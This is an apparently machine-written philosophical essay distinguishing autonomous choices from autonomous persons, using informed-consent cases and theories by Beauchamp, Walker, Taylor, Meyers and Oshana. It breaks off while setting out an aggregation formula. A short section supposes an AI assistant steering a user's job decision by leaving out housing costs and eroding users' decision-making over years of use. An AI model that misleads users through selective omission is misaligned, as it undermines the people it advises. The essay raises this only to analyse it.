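# Autonomous choices and autonomous persons: the distinction and how to measure influence on each

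## Two things that can be called autonomous

Autonomy means self-government. Philosophers apply the word both to people who direct their own lives and to individual choices. The two kinds of autonomy usually occur together, because someone who directs their own life makes most of their choices for themselves. But either can occur without the other, and the standard examples come from medicine.

In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress describe a capable patient who signs a consent form for a procedure without reading or understanding it. This patient is able to act autonomously but fails to do so in this case. They also describe patients in mental institutions who cannot care for themselves and are legally incompetent. Some of these patients still say which meals they would like, refuse medications and phone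 acquaintances, and Beauchamp and Childress accept that these can be autonomous choices.

A patient who signs a consent form without reading it may be acting out of trust in the doctor. Beauchamp and Childress allow that, in some contexts, such an act autonomously authorizes the doctor to proceed, but they deny that it autonomously authorizes the procedure, since the patient lacks material information about it. A person can therefore deliberately hand over a decision and still not have made the decision that follows.

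### Feinberg's four senses

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" and first described states. The philosopher Joel Feinberg notes in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983) that the earliest recorded English use, from 1623, is political, and he suggests that "personal autonomy" is a metaphor taken from politics.

Feinberg finds that the word "autonomy" has four senses when applied to a person. It can mean the capacity to govern oneself, which is a matter of degree. It can mean the actual condition of self-government and the virtues that go with it. It can also mean an ideal of character based on that condition. Finally, it can mean a right, the sovereign authority to govern oneself, which Feinberg treats as absolute within a person's own moral boundaries, much as a state's authority is within its territory.

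Capacity is the most basic of these. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), someone who exercises the capacity effectively is in the condition of autonomy. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, show that someone can have the capacity without being in the condition. A hostage keeps the capacity for self-government and would use it again on release, but does not govern their own life while captive. An infant has only the potential to develop the capacity.

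Feinberg's list concerns persons, and only part of it applies to single choices. Capacity does not, because a choice has no abilities, although one can ask whether a person has the abilities that a particular choice requires. The ideal does not apply either, because it describes a person's whole character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) says that very few people, if any, may live up to it. Acting in character is not a test of whether a choice is autonomous, because, as Beauchamp and Childress point out, people can act autonomously when they act out of character and can fail to do so when they act in character.

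The right belongs to persons, but it very often protects a particular choice, even one that is not autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a man who refuses a safe, beneficial and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to convince him of the mistake. His refusal is uninformed, so it cannot count as autonomous, yet accepted practice forbids the doctors to force the operation on him. Some philosophers answer that "autonomy" here means a domain in which a person has the final say, informed or not. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help us tell whether an influence has interfered with a choice, since the man has the same right to refuse whether or not he understood the facts.

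The remaining sense, the actual condition of self-government, is the only one that fits both levels directly. A person can govern their life and can also govern what they do at a given moment. Whether an influence took a choice away is a question about this condition in a single decision. Over a whole life, the capacity for self-government matters too, because an influence may weaken or strengthen it.

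### Informed consent and decision-making capacity

Informed consent forced medicine to look at single choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and "decisionally-capacitated", which means that the person is able to make the decision. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is normally impermissible without such consent, even if every doctor involved recommends it.

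The requirement to obtain consent is fairly recent. Hippocratic advice was to conceal most things from the patient, and for centuries people assumed that the doctor knew best. After the Nazi medical experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". In the 1970s, respect for autonomy became the leading justification for asking patients and research subjects to consent. Competing justifications include protecting patients' health and preventing deceit and assault.

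In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) developed a detailed theory of the autonomy justification, which rests on separating persons from their actions. In a later chapter, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they argue that "informed consent" has two meanings that lawyers and doctors tend to confuse. One is autonomous authorization, in which the patient understands the proposal, is free of control by others, and intentionally gives a professional permission to go ahead. The other is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of the hospital or the law.

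Each kind of consent can exist without the other. In an example Faden and Beauchamp invent, a nineteen-year-old named Carol decides, after long thought and detailed talks with the transplant team, to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her authorization is autonomous, but it is not effective because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her parents sue. The reverse happens under a North Carolina statute they cite, which counts a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. The patient with the unread form has therefore given valid consent under that rule.

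Some critics would see some merit in the rule. Suppose a doctor offers a simple explanation that the patient could follow if she tried, but she does not bother. It is hard to blame the doctor for the poor quality of her choice, and on one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, what matters is that she had the opportunity to choose well. Defenders of the autonomy justification reply that a researcher who sees that a volunteer has not grasped the significant risks of a study has a reason to explain again or recruit someone else, because the volunteer's autonomy matters. The reply seems right on this point. Someone can have a fair chance to understand and still not understand, and having had the chance cannot substitute for understanding in judging how autonomous the choice was.

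Before asking for consent, a doctor has to know whether the person can give it. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Faden and Beauchamp call it competence and describe it as a gatekeeper, because it separates people whose consent doctors should seek from those for whom someone else must decide. Other writers use "competence" for court rulings and "capacity" for clinicians' judgments. Beauchamp and Childress drop that distinction because the practical effects are often the same.

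The older approach was to judge the whole person. The law traditionally presumed that someone who could not manage an estate was also unfit to vote, marry or make medical decisions. Beauchamp and Childress mention a classic case in which a physician argued that a patient was incompetent to decide because of epilepsy, although many people with epilepsy can make most decisions. They object that competence is the ability to perform a task, so a person can be judged incompetent only at a particular task. Someone who cannot handle their finances may be quite able to decide whether to join a medical study. The ability also changes over time, in some illnesses from hour to hour. A person in an acute manic phase may be unable to consent to treatment that they could accept or refuse at other times.

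Judging the person as a whole can also make a choice seem autonomous when it is not. Beauchamp and Childress report the case of a woman with an acute disc problem who wanted to control her back pain with a brace, which had worked for her before. Her surgeon, who was eminent and the only one in the city suited to treat her, pressed for an operation. She was ill, frightened and deferential by temperament, and when he put the surgical permit in front of her she was psychologically unable to refuse. They judge her competent to choose in general but not on that occasion. Someone assessing only her general competence would have found her competent, and her signature would have looked like consent.

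Capacity therefore does not fit neatly into either level. It is an ability of the person, but doctors assess it for one decision. Having it does not make the resulting choice autonomous, as the unread form shows. For Faden and Beauchamp, a legal or psychiatric finding of incompetence does not stop a sufficiently autonomous authorization from being an informed consent in their first, non-legal meaning, though the finding may well stop it from being an effective one.

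### The matching vocabularies

Writers outside medical ethics draw much the same distinction under other names. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local autonomy, which applies to particular actions, from global autonomy, which applies to agents as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous persons in general but, on some accounts, can't control their smoking. Rubel and colleagues add the opposite case. Bari lives in an isolated community with little money, and her family expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband. She has local autonomy because she has plenty of latitude in how she does these things, but she has very little say over the course of her life.

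The philosopher Diana Meyers uses a third pair of terms, episodic and programmatic, in *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz* (2013), a revised German version of part of her book *Self, Society, and Personal Choice*. She calls self-direction episodic when a person asks what they really want to do in the situation at hand and acts on the answer, and programmatic when they ask how they want to live. Her example is Martin, a doctor's son whose parents prepared him from childhood to follow his father into medicine and taught him to feel deeply guilty if he let them down. At forty he is a respected and wealthy surgeon who has never seriously considered doing anything else. Meyers does not think his career is autonomous, though she grants that he may make episodically autonomous medical decisions every day.

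| Used of a choice | Used of a person | What the terms bring out |
|---|---|---|
| autonomous choice or action | autonomous person | the thing that the word describes |
| local | global | how much of a life is in question |
| episodic | programmatic | "what do I want to do now?" against "how do I want to live?" |
| decision-level | person-level | the scale at which to look for an influence |

The rows match closely but not perfectly. A smoker's habit counts as "local" even though it covers thousands of cigarettes over many years. Martin's choice of profession was arguably one decision, but Meyers classes it as programmatic because it settled so much of his life. The last row avoids some of these mismatches. Decision-level autonomy is the degree to which a particular choice is a person's own. Person-level autonomy is the degree to which someone can govern their life over time and does so,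 which includes both the capacity and the condition on Feinberg's list.

### Why AI assistants raise both questions

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people talk to in ordinary language. It answers questions, gives advice and can carry out some tasks for them. People ask it many of the questions they would otherwise ask a doctor, a colleague or a friend, so it has chances to influence their decisions.

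Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city, and the answer emphasizes the salary but leaves out the cost of housing. If they accept the job, we can ask whether that choice was their own. Did they understand what they were accepting, and did the answer steer them into it? This is a decision-level question, like the one about the patient's signature.

Now suppose the same person takes every sizeable decision to the assistant for two years. This raises the different question of whether they are becoming more or less able to choose. They might learn from the exchanges and get better at weighing offers, or lose the habit of working such things out. The job decision alone would not show which. Heavy use would not show it either, because handing a question over can itself be an autonomous act, as it may be for the patient who trusts the doctor.

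Both questions still arise even when advice is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of patients refusing treatments that a large language model reliably predicts they would be glad to have had. Such a prediction would be strong evidence about the patient's welfare, but a doctor who acted on it despite the patient's refusal would still be making the decision in the patient's place.

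Rubel and colleagues write about automated decision systems more generally, but their reason for keeping the levels apart applies to assistants with little change. Manipulating someone in a single case can be wrong even when it is far too minor to damage their overall ability to govern their life, so a test of users' general abilities could miss it. They also argue that people who are not being manipulated today may still lack global autonomy, because they may have formed their values and preferences under limiting conditions. An assistant could become one of those conditions over years of use, even if each of its answers passed a check on its own.

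## Faden and Beauchamp's account of an autonomous choice

To judge whether an influence took a choice away from someone, we need a standard for when a choice is their own. Faden and Beauchamp proposed that a choice is autonomous when the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influence. All three conditions concern what someone does on one occasion, whatever they are like in general. Beauchamp has restated the account several times since 1986. Beauchamp and Wobber (2014) explain the conditions in some detail in *Autonomy in chimpanzees* because they want to know whether an ape can meet them.

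### The three conditions

A person acts intentionally when what they do matches a plan they had in mind, that is, some representation of the steps involved. Accidentally dropping a plate is therefore not intentional. The person need not want everything the plan brings about. Beauchamp and Wobber point out that a patient can intentionally consent to being scarred by an operation without aiming at the scar, and that people can intentionally do things they detest doing. Beauchamp and Childress hold that intentionality does not come in degrees.

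Understanding comes in degrees. Someone with full understanding would correctly grasp everything that describes the act and every foreseeable result of doing it or not doing it. Almost nobody understands a decision that fully, so Beauchamp and Wobber require only enough understanding to make the decision competently. A patient, for example, does not have to know what the surgeon knows. Illness, immaturity and bad explanations can all reduce a person's understanding.

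False beliefs complicate the understanding condition. According to White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, Faden and Beauchamp first claim that an act based on a relevant false belief is less than fully autonomous. But because it is often hard to tell which beliefs are true, and medical outcomes are uncertain, they end by asking whether the evidence available to the person justifies the belief. A patient who knew that an operation fails one time in twenty still understood what she agreed to, even if hers failed.

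Freedom from control comes in degrees too. People can resist most influences, such as advice, affection and education, but not coercion and some kinds of manipulation. Versions of the account differ on whether control from within the person reduces autonomy. In their 1986 definition of informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp mention only control by others, and Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, notes that they discuss internal control without counting it against autonomy. Beauchamp's later versions do count it, and the hardest cases depend on this addition. Beauchamp and Wobber list uncontrollable desires, uncontrollable rage and mental illness.

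### Where to draw the line

Understanding and freedom from control, two of the three conditions, come in degrees. But a surgeon needs a yes or no answer about whether a patient's choice is autonomous, so somebody has to decide how much of each is enough.

If autonomy required full understanding or full control, almost nothing people do would be autonomous. Beauchamp and Childress designed the account to fit the assumption that the everyday choices of generally competent people are autonomous. The philosopher Edmund Wall has argued that an agent who exercises any control over their behavior acts voluntarily to that degree. Beauchamp and Wobber reply that this may be true of voluntariness, but that an act must meet some threshold above zero to count as autonomous. They set that threshold at a substantial degree of both understanding and control.

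What counts as substantial depends on the decision, because different decisions require a person to know different facts and withstand different pressures. Beauchamp and Childress give the examples of choosing a university, hiring an employee and agreeing to surgery. A student who knows little about a course may know enough to enroll, since they can transfer later, but a patient agreeing to have an organ removed needs to know more because the removal can't be undone.

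Beauchamp and Childress admit that the threshold for an autonomous choice may look arbitrary, but say that people can set it carefully once they know what the decision is for. They do not set it for any particular decision, and Beauchamp and Wobber say that nobody, to their knowledge, has supplied a proper analysis of the threshold. Without one, two assessors could agree on everything a patient understood and every pressure she was under, yet disagree about whether her choice was autonomous.

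Research on chimpanzees gives some idea of how little an autonomous act might require. In one experiment that Beauchamp and Wobber describe, a researcher put food in two clear boxes and turned her back. One box's door opened silently, and the other's made a loud scratching noise. The chimpanzees had already learned to open both. Without any training in theft, they went to the quiet one, apparently because they knew the researcher would hear the other and take the food away. Beauchamp and Wobber cite the result as evidence that chimpanzees act on an understanding of their situation. From a wide range of such studies, they conclude that chimpanzees can act autonomously, but they leave open whether chimpanzees are persons. On this account, an autonomous act requires neither a life plan nor reflection on one's own motives.

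### The conditions applied to an operation

Suppose a man with painful gallstones agrees to have his gallbladder removed. He signs the consent form in order to allow the operation, so he acts intentionally. He knows that the surgeon will remove the organ while he is under anesthetic, that there is a small risk of serious injury, and that he can expect more attacks if he refuses. He doesn't need to know the names of the ducts the surgeon has to avoid. The surgeon recommends the operation, and his wife is tired of driving him to the hospital at night. Both have influenced him, but he could have said no to either of them. His consent is therefore substantially autonomous.

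Small changes to the case could make his choice non-autonomous. If he thought the form was for a scan, he would have signed it on purpose without intentionally agreeing to surgery. If he knew it was for surgery but believed that the organ would grow back, he would have acted intentionally without understanding. If the surgeon had told him, falsely, that he would die within the week, he would have lacked understanding and also been under the surgeon's control. If his employer had threatened to dismiss him unless he had the operation before the busy season, he might have understood everything and still not been free. Whether he was free would depend on how severe the threat was and how well he could resist it.

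In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp say that a patient's autonomous agreement is informed consent only if the patient also authorizes the procedure, which is more than going along with it. A patient may submit to a doctor's orders without authorizing them, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. Patients who authorize a procedure take on responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out, and they must understand that they are doing so.

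Faden and Beauchamp don't think informed consent requires disclosure or joint decision-making, though both are familiar parts of medical practice. A physician who is about to have an operation may already know all about it, so her consent can be informed without anyone disclosing anything. It also makes no difference who first suggested the operation, and Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make every decision about treatment.

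### Consent under the rules

Carol, the kidney donor, satisfies all of these requirements. Her sister was born with only one kidney, so Carol had years to consider what she would do if the need arose. She gave informed consent in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense, autonomous authorization, but not in their second sense, effective consent, because of her age. Other rules might require a witness or a day's wait between the request and the operation, but a patient whose witness fails to turn up has authorized the operation just as fully as if the witness had come.

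Institutions have a practical reason for using such rules. A hospital can more easily check whether a doctor disclosed the risks and the patient signed than what went on in the patient's mind, and it can discipline staff who skip a step. Faden and Beauchamp accept this, and they agree that rules must also be fair to doctors and compatible with good care. But they think the first sense is the standard for judging the second. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and lets through fewer consents that are not autonomous.

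The law wrongly rejects Carol's autonomous authorization. The North Carolina statute that validates an unread form makes the opposite error by accepting an authorization that isn't autonomous. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. If a state lowered the age of consent, it would stop excluding people like Carol, but it would also admit some nineteen-year-olds who had hardly thought about their decision. Anyone who designs a test of whether choices are autonomous faces the same tradeoff.

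### Competence as a gatekeeper

Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as part of the rules for consent, where it determines whose consent doctors must seek. They base it on the idea of an autonomous person. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to seek an autonomous person's consent, while the duty to act for a person's good requires some other way of deciding when that person is not autonomous.

The abilities underlying competence vary continuously. An experienced surgeon is probably more competent to consent to surgery than a frightened young soldier. But institutions that use competence as a gatekeeper treat everyone above a cutoff as equally entitled to decide, and value judgments help to settle where the cutoff goes. Institutions also use age as a substitute for maturity, experience and good judgment because it is much easier to assess. In Carol's case, judging by age led to the wrong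 conclusion.

Official competence does not affect whether a patient consents in the first sense, but the patient's abilities do. Someone who cannot follow any explanation of an operation cannot authorize it, because they do not understand it. This would be true even if a court had declared them competent.

Roberts (2018) would give competence a larger role. Because philosophers dispute the meaning of autonomy more than that of competence, Roberts argues that people should earn protection from interference by demonstrating competence, and that riskier decisions should require a higher standard. This might be a better rule for deciding whom to leave alone, but it does not replace the three conditions, because a competent person who signs a form without reading it would still meet the standard.

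If persons and choices can each be autonomous or not, there are four combinations.

| | Autonomous choice | Nonautonomous choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous person** | The man with gallstones, who understands the operation and could refuse it | The capable patient who signs the form without reading it |
| **Nonautonomous person** | A patient in a mental institution who cannot care for himself but refuses a medication he knows and dislikes | A patient with advanced dementia who signs the form believing that it is a letter to her sister |

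Carol belongs at the top left, alongside the man with gallstones. State law treats her as unable to consent, but nothing in the story suggests that she can't run her own life. Legal status is therefore also separate from autonomy of the person, although a finding of incompetence is often reasonable evidence that someone's capacities are impaired.

A gatekeeper who considers only whether the person is autonomous will usually be right about the man with gallstones and the woman with dementia, and wrong about the other two patients. Faden and Beauchamp do not say how common patients like those two are. Judging the person alone might do little harm in a surgical ward full of attentive adults, but a great deal in a psychiatric ward.

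### Choices against one's own values

Critics have argued that a choice can pass all three tests without being the person's own. Walker's example is Desiree, a committed feminist who thinks it is immoral for women to have cosmetic surgery because doing so gives in to standards of attractiveness set by men and undermines other women. She nevertheless has an overwhelming, impulsive desire for breast implants. The desire horrifies her and she can't explain it, but she acts on it by going to a plastic surgeon. She goes intentionally, she has the facts right, nobody has pressured her, and she has no addiction or psychiatric disorder. Walker concludes that her choice satisfies the account but is not autonomous, because she is not ruling herself when she makes it.

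One well-known theory gives the result Walker wants. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin distinguish first-order desires, such as the desire to drink, from second-order desires about which of those desires to have or act on. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want not to want it. On this theory, someone acts autonomously only if they accept, at the higher level, the desire that moves them. Desiree does not accept hers, so on this theory she does not act autonomously. Walker does not adopt this theory or any other, but she claims that an adequate account must address how a choice relates to the self or the will, and that the three conditions leave this out.

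Faden and Beauchamp had considered a fourth condition of this sort, which they called authenticity, and rejected it. White reports that they thought it described a kind of agent when they wanted a test for actions, and that they thought it demanded too much, since people deliberately depart from their settled values and many choices have nothing to do with those values. Beauchamp and Childress make this second objection to Frankfurt and Dworkin with two examples. Shoppers choose snacks without ever reflecting on their desire for them, and people cheat on their spouses while truly wishing not to be that sort of person. Almost everyone regards these as autonomous actions, but a theory that requires higher-order approval would disqualify both.

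The snack example does not work as an objection to Walker. As White points out, Frankfurt and Dworkin tried to avoid requiring explicit reflection, and they can require only that a person's desires at the two levels correspond. An even weaker test, which excluded only choices that conflict with a person's settled values, would count the snack choices as autonomous but not Desiree's.

The example of the unfaithful spouse is a much better reply, because he closely resembles Desiree. He acts against values he sincerely holds, but few people would accept "it wasn't really my choice" as an excuse. Acting against one's own values is therefore not enough to make a choice nonautonomous.

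Desiree might differ from the spouse in that her desire is overwhelming. If she could have resisted it, she is in the same position as he is, and the choice is hers. If she could not, the desire controlled her. Beauchamp's later versions classify her choice as nonautonomous without a fourth condition, because they count internal control. The 1986 version cannot do this, since no other person is controlling her. So if she could not resist the desire, she is a counterexample to the original account but not to the revised one.

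Walker has another argument that does damage the revised account. A parent who snatches a child from a ladder may love the child too much to be able to live with doing anything else. An interrogator ordered to torture a prisoner may be unable to do it because it is wrong. Each acts on an internal influence he cannot resist, yet these actions are about as autonomous as actions get. So irresistibility alone cannot make an internal influence a controlling one. Walker says that what matters is whether the influence belongs to the self or acts on it from outside.

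Walker's objection succeeds here because Beauchamp and his co-authors have no worked-out account of how to recognize internal control. Beauchamp and Childress give mental illness as an example but no principle for recognizing others, and Beauchamp and Wobber simply stipulate that an adequate theory will allow for internal control. According to White, Faden and Beauchamp thought authenticity was the most promising way to capture both internal and external controlling influences.

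One possible repair is to say that an inner force controls a person when they can neither resist it nor accept it as their own. Desiree would then be controlled if her desire is irresistible, but the loving parent, the shopper and the unfaithful spouse would not be. Higher-order attitudes would matter again, but only in the few cases where someone cannot do otherwise. This repair also faces an objection that Beauchamp and Childress raise against Frankfurt and Dworkin. A strong craving can cause a person to approve of it, so an addict's acceptance of the addiction might itself be an effect of the addiction.

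Walker's two other patients are less of a problem for the account. William has had knee surgery and fully agrees that he should do his exercises at home, but he never gets around to them. Walker counts his inactivity as intentional in the thin sense that the account requires, but this is doubtful because William has no plan to skip the exercises. If his inactivity is not intentional, it already fails the account's test for autonomy.

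Tim is thirty and has colon cancer that doctors could very probably cure. He refuses treatment because he has lost his taste for living at the moment, although he admits he would have accepted it a month ago and would accept it a year from now. A psychiatrist finds no depression. Walker calls his decision a failure of practical rationality. The three conditions include no test of rationality, and adding one would worsen a problem with competence assessments. White cites ethicists who have seen assessors treat a seriously irrational decision as proof that the patient did not understand, so a patient may be judged competent when agreeing to a treatment and incompetent when refusing it. The harm Tim will suffer gives his doctor a strong reason to keep arguing with him, and Walker agrees that this harm is the real issue in his case.

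In practice, Walker is closer to the people she criticizes than her examples suggest. She thinks doctors should mostly abide by the decisions of autonomous persons, even when a particular decision is not autonomous. She allows that whether the decision is autonomous may matter more when someone, like Desiree, asks for a procedure they do not medically need.

White proposes a more limited role for authenticity. She agrees that it has no place in everyday choices, but argues that assessors need it when the stakes are high and they disagree with the patient. Her best evidence is two of Faden and Beauchamp's examples. One patient believes he will burn in hell if he accepts a blood transfusion. Another knows that half the people with her condition die in a certain operation but is sure she will survive because she is a fighter. Faden and Beauchamp describe both beliefs as contestable but offer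 no way to tell whether either compromises understanding.

White looks at what each patient cares about. The belief about hell belongs to a faith around which the patient has built his life, so it is part of the basis on which he decides. The belief about survival is a prediction, and if it is wrong, acting on it may defeat the patient's goal of staying alive. This usefully adds to the condition of understanding, because without it assessors are liable to use their own values to decide which beliefs are reasonable. But a person's past values can also mislead assessors. Beauchamp and Childress take a case from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska in which a patient who had always opposed invasive treatment at the end of life discovered that he wanted the extra days. An assessor who relied on his past values would have overruled a choice that was his own.

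### Ignorance and false belief

Walker thinks the account's conditions count too many choices as autonomous, whereas Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, thinks one of the conditions should be dropped. On Taylor's view, neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous.

Taylor's main example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons. He believes that they are a few inches long. When he meets some ordinary raccoons in America, he is alarmed and calls the police to report monstrous ones. Taylor argues that Seamus directed himself throughout, because he saw what he took to be a danger, decided what to do about it and did it. His belief was false because of the size of raccoons, which cannot determine whether he governed himself. Likewise, facts about a drug cannot determine whether a patient was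 autonomous in taking it.

Other people's intentions can determine whether a choice is autonomous, however. Taylor imagines a patient with high blood pressure who refuses to take any drug with sexual side effects, and three doctors who might prescribe him one. The first knows about the side effects but lies because she wants him to take the drug. The second sincerely believes there are none. The third knows about them but gives him a list, compiled by someone else, that omits them, and is too lazy to correct it. She doesn't care whether he takes the drug and would answer truthfully if he asked. The patient forms the same false belief in each case. Taylor holds that only the lying doctor takes away his autonomy, because only she set out to make the decision for him.

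That leaves the question of why doctors should inform patients at all. Taylor answers that patients need information in order to consent, even though autonomy requires less. In Taylor's example, a woman's religion forbids anyone to break human skin intentionally. She agrees to a lung biopsy, believing that it involves only a tube down the throat, and her doctor does not realize that she has misunderstood. Taylor says she was autonomous in trying to consent, but she did not consent to being cut open.

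The argument about the raccoons does not apply to Faden and Beauchamp's final position. Taylor quotes their statement that false beliefs make an action less than fully autonomous, but White shows that they later replace true belief with justified belief. Whether Seamus's belief was justified depends on what he had seen and heard, and so on facts about him as well as about the world.

The claim that self-direction cannot depend on outside facts also has a problem. Taylor quotes the philosopher Sarah Buss, who says that if I do one thing in the mistaken belief that it is not another, there is an obvious sense in which I have not authorized myself to do the other. Taylor responds by separating an attempt from its success. A bride who gets the required words wrong has autonomously tried to marry but failed. The distinction is sound, but it does not help against Faden and Beauchamp, who ask whether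 the patient authorized this operation, not whether she directed her own attempt. The woman who had the biopsy did not authorize the incision, and Taylor agrees with them about that and about the need to inform her. Their remaining disagreement is mostly over whether to call what was missing autonomy or consent.

Another of Taylor's arguments is stronger. Suppose someone buys a brand-name medicine without knowing that her insurance would have paid for a chemically identical generic. She would have chosen differently had she known, but it would be strange to deny that the purchase was her own choice. If missing any such fact made a choice nonautonomous, almost nobody would choose a meal or a partner autonomously, because there is nearly always a better option they have not heard of. Faden and Beauchamp can reply that they require only substantial understanding. But they then need a way to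 pick out the facts that matter, and Taylor has shown that it is not enough to ask whether a fact would have changed the decision. So even if withholding a fact has a large influence effect (the difference between what people choose with an influence and what they would have chosen without it), this does not prove that the people who lacked the fact chose nonautonomously.

The patient understands equally little with each of the three doctors, so a test of what he knows would produce the same score every time. The lie differs from the honest mistake because it also puts him under the doctor's control, and to find that out someone would have to ask what the doctor was trying to do. Faden and Beauchamp can accept this without giving up the condition of understanding. Similarly, a person who takes a job after an AI assistant leaves out the cost of housing lacks a fact that bears on the decision,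 however the omission came about. On Taylor's view, the omission takes the choice away only if somebody meant it to steer the person.

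## What makes a person autonomous, and why it is not a sum of choices

A patient can meet all three of Faden and Beauchamp's conditions when she agrees to an operation and still have very little say over the rest of her life. Philosophers who treat autonomy as a feature of persons ask what it takes to have a say over one's life. Gerald Dworkin looks at how people regard their own motives, Diana Meyers at how they plan their lives, and Marina Oshana at the power other people have over them.

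### Motives, plans and circumstances

*The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) holds that people are autonomous only if they accept their motives as their own and their acceptance meets certain procedural constraints. These constraints would presumably rule out acceptance implanted by a hypnotist.

This theory seemed to explain why Desiree's visit to the plastic surgeon was not autonomous. In a later book, however, Dworkin treats autonomy as a feature of a whole way of living, which "can only be assessed over extended portions of a person's life". Pugh (2020) quotes and disputes this remark in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin thinks particular acts are a matter of freedom, not autonomy. If so, one visit to a surgeon cannot show whether Desiree is autonomous. We would have to know how she usually deals with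 desires she doesn't accept.

According to Meyers, people govern their lives by using a set of skills to find out what they want, decide what sort of person to be, and act accordingly. Martin, the surgeon whose parents chose his career, never developed these skills. Meyers contrasts him with Sharon, whose father coached tennis and hoped she would love sport as he did, but took care not to push her. Sharon won a tennis scholarship, tried courses in many subjects, and came to dislike the rivalry on the team. She weighed the money she could earn from tennis against her other interests, asked about other ways to pay for college, and left the team to become a physiotherapist. Like Martin, she ended up close to her father's line of work, but she got there by asking herself what she wanted.

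On Meyers's view, autonomous people have life plans that they worked out in this way. Meyers describes a life plan as a mostly schematic picture of a life worth living, always open to revision, and thinks that almost every healthy person has one.

A person's plan can also affect whether their smaller choices are autonomous. When Sharon's coaches try to lure her back, she turns them down without thinking about it again. Meyers treats these quick refusals as autonomous because they follow from a plan that is Sharon's own. At college, Martin picked the least demanding courses he could find outside the sciences. Meyers says these choices were not autonomous, because they followed from a plan he had adopted under his parents' influence and never questioned. But he presumably knew what the courses involved, and nobody forced him to take them, so his choices would pass Faden and Beauchamp's test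 unless his guilt amounted to an inner controlling influence.

Oshana argues that people can accept their motives, plan their lives carefully and still lack autonomy. Rubel and colleagues describe her example of a woman who chooses to be the "angel of the house". The woman values being subservient to her husband, has reflected on it, finds the life wholly satisfying, and does not believe that she is inferior. But she has no say in the family's important decisions and lacks the education, work skills and connections to change her situation. Oshana concludes that the woman is not autonomous, even though she designed the arrangement herself.

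Oshana's opposite example is a successful, well-educated and financially independent woman who would like to live under a controlling partner but doesn't. The woman fails to live by her own values, but Oshana still counts her as autonomous because her circumstances leave her in charge of her life.

The two women differ in their "substantive independence". To have it, people must be safe from others harming them on a whim and able to hold values that more powerful people dislike without reprisals. Others must not control them through money or mislead them in ways that limit their agency. Oshana also requires a variety of worthwhile options, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone who can only choose between eating bland food now and eating it later has a choice, but does not control their diet.

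The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that some feminists doubt whether a theory of autonomy should promote self-sufficiency, because the ideal suggests the "self-made man" and seems to count close relationships against a person. This worry applies less to Oshana than her terminology suggests, because she allows people to depend on an employer or the state if the support has no improper conditions and nobody can withdraw it arbitrarily.

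Her verdict on monks is harder to accept. She thinks that someone who submits to a strict religious order lacks autonomy even if submitting fits his deepest values. This need not disrespect his choice, since his decision to join can be fully autonomous even though the order runs his life from then on. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh, 2023) suggests that thinking of autonomy as extending over time helps to show how it can be compatible with deference. A monk who knows he could leave next year has kept more control over his life than one who could not leave.

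### Ali and Bari

Rubel and colleagues use two invented people to show that a person can have global autonomy without local autonomy, or local without global. One of them, Ali, controls most aspects of her life and does more or less as she pleases, but her employer routinely gives her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for different ones. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy over the circumstances of her job, and they say this would be true even if she could easily find another job.

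Bari is in the reverse position: she can decide how to meet her family's expectations but not whether to meet them. Rubel and colleagues point out that her family might enforce the expectations strictly, or she might have absorbed them and come to prefer the life she has. Either way, she lacks global autonomy. In the second case, asking her whether she is content would not reveal the problem.

Bari is a clear example of local autonomy without global autonomy. Ali is a less clear example of the reverse, because all her choices may have met the three conditions. She understands her situation and asks for what she wants, but doesn't get it. She lacks power over one area of her life, but that doesn't make any of her choices defective. The capable patient who signs a consent form without reading it is a better example of an autonomous person making a nonautonomous choice.

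### The aggregation argument

None of this yet shows that the two levels are independent. A student can fail one exam and still have a high average, although the average consists of nothing but exam marks. Perhaps people are autonomous overall when enough of their choices are. Pugh discusses this view and cites the philosopher John Christman for it. The argument for it can be set out in four steps:

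1. People govern their lives by making choices, and in no other way.
2. Each choice adds to a person's self-government to the degree that the choice is autonomous.
3. How much a choice adds does not depend on the person's other choices.
4. So a person's autonomy is the total of the autonomy in their choices.

The total needs some adjustment, or people could become more autonomous just by making more choices. A weighted average avoids this and lets a choice of career count for more than a choice of lunch. If *a* is how autonomous a choice is, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its importance, then over *n* choices

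person-level autonomy = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

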